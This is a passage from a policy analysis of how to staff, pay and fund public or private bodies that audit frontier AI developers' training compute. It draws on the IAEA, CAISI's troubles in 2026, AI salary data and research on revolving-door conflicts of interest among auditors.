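Even if governments can't spare many people now, they could hire more. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine auditing regimes to work out when this makes sense. Eight are American and cover aircraft certification, medical software, company accounts, credit ratings, radio devices, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defense contractors. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

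They found that public bodies do more of the auditing where the work is "critical", meaning that the risks are severe and uncertain, the evidence is sensitive, and checking a company's claims is expensive. Public bodies are also more involved where a few companies dominate the market. Aviation and nuclear cybersecurity fit this description, and government staff there help write the rules, collect evidence and judge it. Radio devices are less dangerous and far more numerous, so private laboratories test them and the government mostly checks the laboratories.

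From these cases they derive a three-step decision process. A policymaker asks how critical the audit is, then who has the staff, skills and access or could build them efficiently, and then which kind of auditor fits both answers. For critical audits, they recommend a public body or private auditors appointed by one. They accept auditors chosen by the company only if the risks are well understood and the tests are standardized.

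They mention audits of computing resources as an emerging field but don't assess them. Applied to compute audits, their steps fairly clearly favor a public body, because parameter counts and cluster layouts are commercially sensitive, a proper check requires access to the hardware, and the methods aren't standardized. Forty audits a year is also few enough for a public body to handle. The argument on risk is weaker, since a wrong compute figure does harm only indirectly, by exempting a dangerous model from legal duties.

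### How many staff a public body would need

Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI. They divide the number of auditing staff in each industry by its revenue and multiply the result by $25 billion, the size of the US generative AI industry in 2024. For aviation this gives

*1,822 staff ÷ $63 billion × $25 billion ≈ 720 staff*

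The same calculation gives about 160 people from medical devices and about 1,670 from nuclear cybersecurity. The nuclear estimate is fragile because it is based on 36 people and a market of about half a billion dollars. If that market were worth $1 billion, the estimate would fall to 900.

Revenue is also a poor measure of auditing work, as the study acknowledges. If the AI industry's revenue reached $100 billion, the aviation ratio would imply a workforce of nearly 2,900 people, even if the same developers trained the same number of models.

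Their second estimate, which adds up individual tasks, is more useful here. In a high-risk future, four kinds of model testing would each take 10 to 100 people for a month. Documenting a model's design and training, the task closest to a compute audit, would take one or two people for a month, or roughly 20 to 40 person-days. That is well below the 100 person-days assumed earlier for a full audit with site visits. Most of the hundreds of staff would therefore test models. A public compute unit of 22 people is consistent with the study and would be a small part of such a body.

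Another limit of the nine cases is that Stein and colleagues describe who audits in each industry but don't measure how well the audits work. In aviation, the US regulator had a large public workforce but still delegated much of its certification work to Boeing employees before two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

### What the United States chose instead

The White House accord of September 2026 instead lets companies hire their own auditors, which Stein and colleagues consider unsuitable for critical audits. They think private firms can audit governance and security, but only if a public body supervises them. ABC News reports that the administration hasn't said how it will monitor the companies.

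This counts against one of the study's supporting claims, though it doesn't refute the recommendation, since a government can ignore good advice. Stein and colleagues expected that strong public interest in AI risks would let governments build up auditing capacity. Public anxiety in the United States grew during 2026, yet CAISI lost staff and influence. Britain did build a large institute, so political choices seem to matter more than public interest alone.

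Brundage and colleagues favor private auditors because they doubt governments' capacity and want auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence. CAISI's experience supports their concern about political influence, because an administration can silence its own testing center with an order but would have to pressure several private firms separately. Their proposal would still let the government approve the standards of the body that oversees the auditors, so it reduces political influence without removing it.

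A compromise between the two proposals would be a public fund that pays private firms to do compute audits and assigns them to developers. Stein and colleagues call such auditors "publicly-appointed" and suggest a standing pool of accredited experts for busy periods. The government would still need permanent staff who can tell a good audit from a bad one, perhaps five or six people.

### The nuclear inspectorate as a precedent

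The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the best-known standing technical inspectorate. Countries declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and the agency's inspectors check that nobody has diverted it to weapons. In the early 2020s it had roughly 280 inspectors for about 1,300 facilities and other locations. Each year they made about 3,000 inspections and other visits and spent about 14,000 days in the field.

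That is one inspector for every four or five sites, and about 50 field days per inspector each year. Preparation, travel, analysis and reports take up much of their remaining time. At the same ratio, the 99 data centers on Epoch AI's list would need 21 inspectors, far fewer than the 138 needed to keep someone at every site on weekdays. The IAEA can cover so many sites because its cameras and tamper-evident seals keep working between visits. Compute auditors would need an equivalent, such as reliable logs on the chips, to safely visit as rarely.

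The IAEA has to teach new inspectors how to inspect, even though it usually hires experienced nuclear specialists. Its recruits have degrees in physics, chemistry or engineering, and usually several years' experience at a nuclear plant, laboratory or national regulator. They take an introductory course of about three months and then work alongside experienced colleagues. Los Alamos, one of the US energy laboratories, has for decades taught them how to measure nuclear material.

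Inspectors usually start on a three-year contract and can normally stay for up to seven years, though there are exceptions. If everyone left after seven years, the agency would have to replace 40 of its 280 inspectors each year. Under the same limit, a compute inspectorate of 22 would lose about three people a year. The limit would bring in people with recent experience of training runs, and recent experience matters more for compute auditors than for nuclear inspectors. But it would also force out the few people who know a developer's systems well.

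The comparison fails because the inspectors measure different things. Plutonium stays in a store, so an inspector can weigh it again next month and find that eight kilograms are missing. After a training run ends, however, only the model and the records remain, and the developer controls both. An inspector who arrives then can still re-run a few steps, but can't recount the operations.

A compute regulator would also have a smaller labor market to recruit from than the IAEA does. Dozens of countries have had nuclear plants and regulators for decades, while only about a dozen developers have trained models above 10^25 FLOP. Another weakness of the IAEA is that it depends on governments' consent, which a compute regulator could avoid. A country can refuse individual inspectors, as Iran did in September 2023 when it barred several of the agency's most experienced ones. A national law could require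 a developer to accept whichever auditor the regulator sends, subject to an appeal over conflicts of interest.

### Hiring and borrowing people

Normal government recruitment is too slow for specialists who have other offers, so agencies use exceptions to the standard hiring rules. NIST has advertised a technical post at CAISI under direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip the usual ranking of applicants. In the notice, NIST justified this by citing a "severe shortage of candidates". Direct hiring shortens the process but doesn't raise the salary or create a budget for the post.

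Secondments, in which people work for an agency temporarily while keeping their old jobs, suit compute audits better because the work comes in bursts. The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets a federal agency borrow people from universities, nonprofits and the energy laboratories for up to two years, renewable for up to two more. It doesn't cover commercial companies, so CAISI could borrow an engineer from Oak Ridge or a university supercomputing center but not from an AI developer. IFP suggests using these assignments and staff on loan from other agencies as a stopgap, but thinks they wouldn't be enough even for a minimal version of CAISI. They might be enough for a compute audit unit, because it would need fewer people.

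CAISI has also used less formal routes. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researchers and collaborations with nonprofits, and the applied systems team takes part in a research fellowship program with two application rounds a year. These routes could bring in academics to develop audit methods, but a guest researcher is a poor choice to sign an audit, because the developer may dispute the conclusion long after the guest has left.

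The EU has the most useful power for this purpose. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model when the developer's documents don't show whether it complies. It can request access to the source code and appoint experts to do the evaluation on its behalf. The experts must have relevant technical knowledge and be independent of any AI developer. This power seems well suited to disputed compute figures, which can determine which of the act's duties apply.

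The Commission can draw these experts from a scientific panel of up to 60 people with renewable two-year terms. When the Commission sought applicants in 2025, it listed compute measurement among the fields it wanted. The panel can also alert the AI Office if a developer hasn't reported a model that appears to meet the conditions for systemic risk. Its members have other jobs, so they could settle a few disputed cases a year but not carry out 40 audits. For permanent capacity, the AI Office needs its own staff, many of whom it hires on contracts of at most six years. It can also borrow officials from EU member states.

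### How a public testing body loses its capacity

CAISI's record in 2026 shows several ways an agency can lose the ability to do its job without being abolished. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, according to Transformer. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised reports of this in a letter on 26 June, weeks after an executive order gave AI security tasks to the heads of the Treasury, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency.

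The next director, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months. Khanna (2026), a member of Congress, asked the Commerce Department in August to explain the changes. His letter also cites a joint British and American assessment, from July, of the Chinese model Kimi K3, so publication hadn't stopped completely. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. By November the center still had no permanent head.

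ABC News reports that some people see an advantage in the closer connection to the White House because it could bring the center more attention and money. It could also help the center get a developer's cooperation. But an auditor's conclusion has to be credible to people who don't trust the administration, and that is harder if staff report informally to the president's office. Transformer's account suggests that access to decision-makers hadn't brought the center much influence. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos days before the government restricted it, but its results apparently had little effect on the decision.

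Anyone planning to rely on a public body for auditors can look for warning signs before signing an agreement. On 30 September 2026, NIST's careers page listed all six CAISI teams as not hiring. NIST had earlier reported a severe shortage of candidates, so the center may still have been short of staff. Other signs are an acting director who also runs another agency, reports that stop without explanation, and developers' documents that no longer mention the body's findings.

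Temporary funding is a less obvious sign. A loan raised CAISI's funding to $15 million for only 2025 and 2026, so without new money its budget falls by a third. The administration has requested $27 million for 2027, and IFP estimates that $84 million would pay for all the tasks in the government's AI plan. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee approved a bill to establish the center in law. That bill would authorize $20 million, according to Transformer. The broader draft by Obernolte and Trahan would authorize $100 million and have CAISI license private auditors. A legal mandate would make the center harder to dismantle, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

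Dependence on contractors is harder to see from outside, because an agency that contracts out every technical task can keep producing reports for years after its last cluster engineer has left. The contractor is effectively supervising itself if the agency's permanent staff couldn't both pass the test for lead auditors and find a planted error in an audit file.

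## Competing with AI developers on pay

An agency that wants to keep its own cluster engineers has to pay them, and AI developers largely set the price. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic typically advertised salaries of about $300,000 to $450,000 for research engineers. Equity can be worth far more. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that stock compensation at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. (A few very large awards probably pull that average up, and staff can't always sell their shares when they want to.)

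METR offers no equity but comes close to AI developers on salary. Its *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, a job posting from late August 2026, lists $402,048 to $578,583 for investigating incidents at developers. *Member of Technical Staff*, a METR posting from March, lists $285,548 to $503,116 for engineers who run its model tests.

The other rows of the table come from official pay scales, the UK institute's postings and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The BLS has no category for emissions verifiers or data-center engineers, so the table uses the closest categories.

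| Role | Yearly pay | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Research engineer at a frontier developer, salary | About $300,000 to $450,000 | OpenAI and Anthropic postings, 2025 |
| Frontier developer, equity | About $1.5 million on average across OpenAI's staff | The Wall Street Journal, December 2025 |
| METR, forensic investigator | $402,048 to $578,583 | METR, August 2026 |
| METR, evaluation engineer | $285,548 to $503,116 | METR, March 2026 |
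| Data-center engineer (electrical engineers) | Median $111,910 | BLS, May 2024 |
| Financial auditor (accountants and auditors) | Median $81,680, best-paid tenth above $141,420 | BLS, May 2024 |
| Emissions verifier (environmental engineers) | Median $104,170 | BLS, May 2024 |
| US federal technical staff | At most $197,200 | Standard federal pay scale, 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute, technical staff | £65,000 to £145,000 | The institute's postings, 2025 |
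| EU AI Office, contract staff | About €50,000 to €110,000 before allowances | EU pay scale, 2025 |

The highest salary on the federal scale is just under half the lowest in METR's forensic posting. Britain's top figure is about the same as the federal one, at $1.30 to the pound. Public salaries are high enough to hire verifiers, auditors and facility engineers, but not cluster engineers who have run a large training job, because they could instead take a job in the first two rows of the table.

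### Why METR can't fill its posts

METR is the clearest example of an employer that has money and still can't hire enough people. 金融界 reports that in August 2026 it was offering pay of up to $503,000 and had only 35 staff. Its founder, Beth Barnes, would like a team several times larger. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage already limits which questions the team can study and that he would be very happy to see the field grow tenfold. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes Barnes as saying that METR and similar groups feel "woefully under-resourced" for the assessments that companies and governments request.

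METR has raised its offers since 2024, when it advertised $180,000 to $420,000 for research engineers. In its March 2026 posting, for similar though not identical work, the bottom of the range is 59% higher and the top is 20% higher. In another listing from about the same month, METR offered $250,000 to $450,000 and said it might pay exceptional researchers much more. METR had about 20 staff in 2024, when it was also advertising for a recruiter (*Technical Recruiter*), and has added about 15 people in the roughly two years since. At that pace, hiring 22 compute auditors would take about three years.

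METR's need for researchers who can invent new tests of AI models only partly explains the pay in the postings, so compute auditors could also be expensive to hire, even if they only apply known formulas. The job that paid up to $503,000 mainly involved software engineering and carrying out evaluations, and METR explicitly contrasted it with research science. The forensic job pays even more, and it is probably the closest thing to a compute auditor's job that anyone currently advertises. Investigators spend up to several weeks inside a developer, usually with one to four colleagues, preserving evidence and reconstructing events from cloud and network logs.

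The forensic job may be hard to fill because it combines several skills. METR wants someone who has investigated serious security incidents from start to finish, can attack a developer's monitoring systems and knows how reinforcement learning shapes a model. A compute audit team can split its work between one person who secures the logs and another who understands training, and neither needs to be able to break into systems. METR's *Careers* also describes a selective hiring process, with coding tests, interviews and, for some candidates, an in-person trial of about two days. Some of METR's difficulty in hiring therefore comes from its own standards, and a body that signs audits should be slow to lower such standards.

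METR's difficulty in hiring is good evidence that two of the five skills, training methods and cluster operation, are hard to recruit for, but it is little evidence about metering or ordinary evidence work. Those two skills account for about eight or nine posts in a team of 22. A recruiter who offered every candidate METR's salary would overpay for most of the team and might still not fill all of those eight or nine posts.

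### Audit rules create competing jobs

The external auditors promised under the White House accord will compete for staff with the companies' internal safety teams, which Stan reported are due by the same date. If each of the six companies hired five people from outside for its team, they would take 30 people in total, or 60 if each hired ten. The compute audits discussed earlier need 22 or 36 people.

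Internal audit jobs at AI developers draw on many of the same people as outside auditing. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, Jonas Schuett proposed a team that is independent of senior management, checks whether risk controls work and reports to the board. Someone who can trace a training run through the scheduler's logs would be useful in such a team, and the developer can offer them equity as well as salary. One of the developer's own engineers could also join the team without changing employer, so outside auditors may lose candidates who never look for a job elsewhere.

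Internal teams can also reduce the work outside auditors have to do. Financial auditors may use the work of a company's internal auditors if they have assessed those auditors' competence and objectivity. If an internal team at each developer kept a reconciled record of chip-hours, a compute audit might take 70 person-days instead of 100, and the periodic case would need 16 auditors instead of 22. The 30-day reduction is a guess, and the outside auditor would still need an independent utilization figure.

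State laws add to the demand. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that Illinois passed an auditing law in July that measures companies against their own promises. A stricter Massachusetts bill, still before the legislature in mid-November, would require a compliance audit every year and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk about every four months. Ten developers with one model each would need 40 assignments a year. At 100 person-days each, these would occupy 22 people, as many as the whole compute audit workforce, and a proper risk evaluation could take much longer. Nat Purser of AVERI, the nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded, calls continuous auditing "a really intensive ask" but doesn't think the problem is insurmountable.

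Large contractors may also compete for technical staff. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Booz Allen, a defense and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading developers, which helps firms like Booz Allen win evaluation work. Firms that win it would need to hire quickly.

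### A budget for 30 people

The table compares three levels of pay for a hypothetical compute audit body with 22 auditors and eight support staff. The first fits within federal limits, the second is a compromise, and the third uses the middle of the ranges in METR's forensic posting and its 2025 posting for an *Operations Lead*, which offered $181,000 to $240,000. The totals include two assumed costs: 30% of salaries for benefits and payroll taxes, and $100,000 per person for offices, travel, secure rooms and equipment.

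| Pay level | Average auditor's salary | Average support salary | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | $170,000 | $110,000 | $9.0 million |
| Compromise | $280,000 | $150,000 | $12.6 million |
| METR | $490,000 | $210,000 | $19.2 million |

All of these costs are small compared with the cost of a large training run. Meta reported using 30.84 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is about $62 million, so even the most expensive version of the body would cost less than a third as much as this one 2024 run. The largest run on Epoch AI's list, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take nearly 350 million H100-hours at 40% utilization. That would cost about $690 million at the same rental price, and a year of audits at METR's pay would cost less than 3% of that amount.

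Each of the accord's six signatories would have a $3.2 million share if the $19.2 million were split equally, which is 0.6% of the revenue at which California's heaviest duties begin.

Pay matters more for an embedded team. An auditor paid at METR's level costs about $737,000 a year with the additions, so the $2 million fee assumed earlier for a team of six would cover fewer than three. The developer would have to pay about $4.4 million for all six, or accept a team with less expensive skills.

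A cheaper option is to pay METR's salaries only to specialists who are in short supply. With eight specialists at $490,000, 14 other auditors at $200,000 and support staff at the compromise level, the body would cost $13.3 million, almost $6 million less than if it paid everyone at METR's level. But a lead auditor might then earn less than half as much as a specialist on the same team. Accounting firms have similar pay gaps, but the partner is usually the one who earns more. The lead auditors would probably need a higher rate too. If there are four, paying them $350,000 each instead of $200,000 would add about $0.8 million.

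### Who could pay

Developers could start paying audit fees immediately, without a new law. The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026) describes a commercial industry forming around OpenAI and Anthropic and raises the question of whether auditors can be independent of the companies that pay them. Matching METR's pay would make an audit firm more dependent on these fees, because it would need more money from each of the same number of clients.

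Philanthropy avoids this and can fund good salaries, as it does at METR. METR's income comes from donors, apart from a small part from a technical assistance contract with the EU AI Office. Large donors could afford a budget of $19 million a year. But donors can lose interest or bring political trouble. Curi notes that some critics have singled out METR staff for ties to effective altruism, a movement that funds much work on AI risk. A developer that disliked an audit could use the same argument against the auditor's donors.

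Government money is steadier in principle, but it usually comes with government pay scales, which would hurt recruitment most at the start. According to Irwin, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on a bill under which the government would do some of the auditing while private organizations build up their capacity. The government would then have to hire the scarcest specialists when it is least able to outbid other employers.

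A levy can avoid both the pay scales and the client relationship. The best American example is the PCAOB, the audit regulator. Congress set it up as a nonprofit in 2002 and let it collect a compulsory fee, mostly from listed companies in proportion to their market value. Its staff are not federal employees, so the federal pay scale doesn't apply to them. In 2025 it had a budget of about $400 million and roughly 900 staff. That is more than $400,000 per employee including offices and technology, close to the $419,000 per person in the compromise budget. Its chair earned about $673,000 and the other board members about $547,000.

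The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, appoints the PCAOB's board and approves its budget. For 2026 it approved a budget of about $362 million that cut the chair's pay by 52% and the other board members' pay by 42%. In 2025 the House had passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work into the SEC, but Senate rules kept the provision out of the final law. A body funded by a levy can set salaries outside civil service pay scales, but it still depends on the politicians and officials who control the levy. For a compute audit body, the law could reduce this risk by fixing a formula for the levy and tying salaries to a published survey of technical pay.

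Basing the levy on developers' revenue is safer than basing it on their declared training compute, because financial auditors already check revenue. Charging in proportion to declared compute would give developers one more reason to declare too little, even though it looks fair.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes another approach, which doesn't require a single large employer. One institution would accredit and fund separate evaluators, instead of having companies select their own vendors, as they do now. This could work for compute audits if the clearinghouse paid rates that reflect the cost of cluster engineers. If it took the lowest bid, audit teams would lack a cluster engineer.

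For a body this small, the best long-term arrangement seems to be levy funding and its own pay scale, with philanthropy or a government grant covering the first year or two. However, the accord is voluntary and cannot impose a levy, which only a legislature can do.

### Why people take such jobs, and why they stay

No salary in the budget comes close to a developer's offer once equity is included. An engineer who gives up a $400,000 salary and $1.5 million in stock for $490,000 at an audit body loses about $1.4 million a year. The candidates are therefore people who want something a developer can't offer or who have already made enough money. METR's president expects clear rules to attract more of them, even without equity. This is plausible because joining a body with a legal mandate is less risky for an engineer than joining one that depends on a company's goodwill.

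Another attraction of auditing is access to frontier training runs. Few jobs outside an AI developer let anyone see how one works, and an auditor may see several. Academics and supercomputing staff might value this access more than an extra $100,000.

Visas can matter as much as salary to a foreign engineer. METR says it can probably sponsor a cap-exempt H-1B, a US work visa for skilled staff that falls outside the annual quota. Nonprofit research organizations and universities can qualify for this exemption, but an ordinary audit firm has to enter the lottery for a place in the quota. A compute audit body's legal form could therefore determine whether it can hire a Swiss cluster engineer in a given year.

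The best evidence suggests that employers can pay high salaries without ending up with people who care only about the money. In 2011 the economists Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi randomly varied the salary that a Mexican government program advertised for local development workers, at 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month. The higher salary drew more capable applicants who were no less motivated by public service, and it raised the share who accepted an offer by about 15 percentage points. Those applicants weren't choosing between a government job and $1.5 million in stock, though, so the result is little help in deciding how much an audit body should pay.

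There is less evidence on retention, and there are no useful figures for AI auditors. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that Anthropic's two-year retention rate was 80%, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Meta was making some of the industry's largest offers that year, so pay alone doesn't explain the ranking. But all three companies pay extremely well, so we can't infer from these figures how many staff an employer would keep if it paid a quarter as much as its rivals.

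Small raises for every auditor are probably a poor way to keep them. If a fifth of the 22 auditors leave each year and each replacement takes six months to become useful, the body loses roughly $1 million a year in salaries and overheads at the compromise level. The same money would pay for a raise of about $36,000 per auditor, but the raise would break even only if it prevented every departure. That is unlikely when a developer can offer a cluster engineer an increase ten times as large. This calculation leaves out the harm to an audit when someone who knows the developer's systems leaves halfway through, which is a reason to spend on the few people who would be hardest to replace.

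A bonus that auditors receive only after three years would encourage them to stay, much as equity does for AI developers' employees. At $150,000 for each of eight specialists, it would cost an average of $400,000 a year before payroll taxes, and less if some left early. It should depend only on length of service, because a bonus for satisfying a developer or signing an audit quickly would reward leniency or haste.

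## Handling conflicts of interest when staff change sides

Most people who can judge a large training run learned how at a developer, and many of them could go back to one. This movement of staff between companies and the bodies that check them is known as the revolving door. A compute audit firm can't ban such moves without losing many of its specialists, so it has to decide which ties to developers matter and how many candidates it would lose by adopting each safeguard.

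### How ties to a developer could change the total

Former employees may end up checking their own decisions. Suppose an engineer helped a developer decide in 2025 that the attempts a model writes during reinforcement learning count as inference. In the earlier example, that choice leaves out 32 of 56 units of compute. As an auditor a year later, the engineer would probably find the choice reasonable and might not list it as a choice at all. (Someone who left on bad terms could err the other way.)

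An auditor who still owns shares in a developer loses money if a finding lowers the share price. On a $1.5 million holding, a 1% drop is a loss of $15,000, and a finding that a model crossed a threshold might not lower the price even that much. Evidence that the developer had deliberately underreported could lower it by 10%, a loss of $150,000. The auditor is therefore most tempted to hide the most serious findings. If a competitor of the developer owns a stake in the audit firm, the worry is instead that the auditor will be too harsh. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026, took an investment from Anthropic in 2025. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

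The prospect of a job with a developer may be worth more to an auditor than shares left over from a previous job there. If being agreeable raises the chance of an offer by five percentage points, it is worth an average of $70,000 for each year in the new job, using the earlier estimate of $1.4 million a year in extra pay. An auditor can be agreeable without falsifying anything. In the distillation example, accepting the developer's view that the teacher model's compute doesn't count lowers the total from 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to 4.2 × 10^24, well below the EU threshold.

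Friendship mostly affects which answers an auditor accepts. Asking a former housemate for the raw counter readings behind a utilization figure is awkward, and reporting that the figure was wrong is more awkward. Financial regulators treat this as a problem. In 2016 the accounting firm EY paid $9.3 million to settle charges that one audit partner had become too close a friend of a client's finance chief and another was in a relationship with a client's chief accounting officer. A study of Chinese listed companies, published the same year by Yuyan Guan, Lixin Su and colleagues, found that auditors who had attended the same university as a client's executives were more likely to give the company a clean opinion.

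### Does the hope of a job soften scrutiny?

One account of inspectors' behavior is that they go easy on companies that might hire them. A rival account is that inspectors who hope to leave have a reason to be thorough, and to be seen to be thorough, because employers want people who are good at the work. Researchers have found support for both.

The best-known evidence for the second account comes from lawyers at the SEC, the securities regulator. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues tracked 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had been tougher on average. Their cases recovered a larger share of investors' losses and more often named the chief executive or led to criminal proceedings. The researchers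 also found some signs of leniency in particular settings, such as among lawyers based in Washington.

By contrast, *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), by Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia, found favoritism among credit rating analysts who left for companies they had rated. The study compared each analyst's rating of the future employer with another agency's rating of the same company at the same time. Before switching, the analysts rated their future employers too generously, but they didn't do this for the other companies they covered. The average favor was only a fraction of a notch on the rating scale. In a 2018 working paper, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted roughly a tenth to a fifth more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient toward firms that looked like prospective employers.

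*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), by David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, uses about 35,000 career histories of US bank regulators. More regulators left for private jobs when and where enforcement was intense, which doesn't fit well with the idea that banks reward leniency with jobs. The researchers think banks were hiring people who understood the rules. That would give regulators an incentive to make the rules complicated, because their knowledge would then be more valuable. For the same reason, a compute auditor who expects to leave shouldn't write the rules for counting compute.

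These results conflict less than they seem to. The SEC lawyers were impressing law firms, not the defendants, and the court filings were public. The credit analysts were rating the company that was about to hire them, and their favoritism showed only when their ratings were compared with another agency's. Compute auditors would be closer to the analysts, because nearly all their likely employers are companies they audit, most of the evidence is confidential, and counting compute leaves plenty of room for judgment. Skill can still help people in that position get hired. Elisabeth Kempf found in 2020 that Moody's analysts with more accurate ratings were more likely to get jobs at investment banks.

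If this reading is right, the most worrying move is from an audit team to the developer it has just audited. An audit body could also make it easier to see how tough its auditors are by publishing who signed each audit and how far the final compute figure differed from the developer's.

Former auditors can also cause trouble after they join a company. In *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (2004), Krishnagopal Menon and David Williams compared US companies that had a former partner of their current audit firm as an officer or director with companies that didn't. In data from the late 1990s, the companies with a former partner made larger unusual accounting adjustments and more often narrowly met analysts' profit forecasts. Auditors may defer to an old colleague, or the colleague may know what they won't check. It may also be that companies with difficult accounts hire former auditors.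 In 2005, Marshall Geiger, David North and Brendan O'Connell found no general pattern of this kind among finance executives hired directly from the company's auditor.

### What KPMG learned from former inspectors

Sometimes a new employee is valuable to a firm because of the confidential information they bring from their old job. In 2015 the accounting firm KPMG, which was doing badly in inspections by its regulator, the PCAOB, hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB's inspection staff. He brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits that the regulator planned to inspect that year. Another PCAOB inspector, Cynthia Holder, soon followed him to KPMG. She got further plans from Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the regulator and was looking for a job at the firm. KPMG partners used the 2016 list to review the selected audits while they could still add to the files. In early 2017 Wada passed on the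 next list, and the scheme came out after a KPMG partner reported it.

Prosecutors charged six people in 2018. Four pleaded guilty, and in 2019 a jury convicted Wada and David Middendorf, who had been in charge of audit quality at KPMG. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million that year to settle this and a separate matter of staff cheating on training tests. In 2023 the courts vacated Wada's and Middendorf's convictions, after an appeals court ruled in another case that a regulator's confidential plans are not "property" under federal fraud law.

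A compute audit's equivalent of the inspection list is the plan of which chips and days the auditors will sample. A developer that knows which seven days of a 67-day run they will examine only has to alter the logs for those seven. The best protection is for the team to draw the dates at random on site, after the developer has handed over a sealed copy of the complete logs. This doesn't rule out any candidates for audit jobs. A law on compute audits should also make leaking an audit plan an offense in itself, so that prosecutors don't have to rely on fraud law.

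### How a cooling-off period shrinks the pool

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions between industry and audit roles. The cost depends on how long people's knowledge stays useful:

*available candidates = leavers per year × (years their knowledge is useful − years barred)*

If three candidates a year come from developers, the upper end of the earlier guess, and their knowledge is useful for three years, nine candidates are available without a bar. The table shows how many remain with one for an audit of a single developer, if the leavers come equally from six developers or if half come from the developer being audited.

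| Bar on former developer staff | Leavers come equally from six developers | Half come from the audited developer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 |
| One year, former employer only | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Two years, former employer only | 8 | 6 |
| One year, all developers | 6 | 6 |
| Two years, all developers | 3 | 3 |

A one-year bar on auditing any developer leaves exactly six candidates for the six training specialists' posts in the embedded teams, so all six would have to accept. A two-year bar leaves too few candidates from this source to fill the posts. A bar on auditing only the former employer excludes far fewer candidates. It lets someone audit a former employer's competitor, but that conflict is weaker and the audit body can disclose it.

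Recent leavers could work as subcontractors while they wait, as long as they only answer set technical questions and never lead an audit. Brundage and colleagues already suggest using subcontractors to supply missing skills. An engineer who left a developer three months ago could explain what its job labels mean, while someone else decides whether those jobs count. US heart associations use a similar arrangement for medical guidelines. Bak-Coleman notes that a panelist with ties to a company that makes a competing drug or device may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. In a compute audit, the subcontractor's framing could settle the matter before anyone else decides, so the lead auditor should get the developer's explanation first and compare the two.

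A private audit firm in California, where several of the largest developers are based, couldn't rely on employment contracts to stop its auditors from leaving for a developer, because the state voids nearly all contracts that restrict where people may work next. US financial audit law puts the burden on the company instead. If someone from the audit team becomes a listed company's chief executive, finance chief or controller, the accounting firm can't audit that company for a year. With only one or two compute audit firms, the same rule would let a developer easily get rid of a strict auditor by hiring one of its staff. It would be safer to bar the individual by law, as the United States does for senior bank examiners, who can't work for a bank they examined until a year after they leave their agency.

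An auditor who has checked all ten developers in the past year would then have no developer left to join, so the audit body should probably pay auditors while they wait. If a fifth of 22 auditors leave each year and half of those go to developers, paying the ones who go to developers half of a $280,000 salary for a year would cost about $308,000, or 2.4% of the compromise budget. Some good candidates would still turn down a job that is hard to leave.

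### Shares that staff can't sell

The simplest rule on equity is that auditors must sell it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) agrees that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they evaluate. But former employees of a private company often can't sell when they want to, because they need the company's permission or have to wait for it to arrange a buyback. Under a strict rule, they would have to give up shares perhaps worth more than several years of an auditor's pay, or stay out of the audit.

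If Anthropic goes ahead with its planned stock market listing, an audit body could then ask recruits from the company to sell all their shares by a fixed date. Listings usually come with a lock-up of about six months in which staff can't sell, so people who join an audit body just before or after the listing would have to start by auditing another developer. Recruits should also sell before they see any confidential records, since an auditor who learns something important about a listed company can't lawfully trade on it.

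Selling the shares also incurs tax. At the top federal rate of 23.8%, the owner of $1.5 million of shares that are almost all gain would owe about $357,000. The owner would probably have to pay most of this eventually, but federal employees whom the government orders to sell can postpone the tax by moving the proceeds into approved investments. Private auditors can't, so a public audit body has a small advantage. The listing may also enlarge the pool of candidates, because people who have sold their shares can more easily afford to work for an auditor's salary.

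### Disclosure, recusal and rotation

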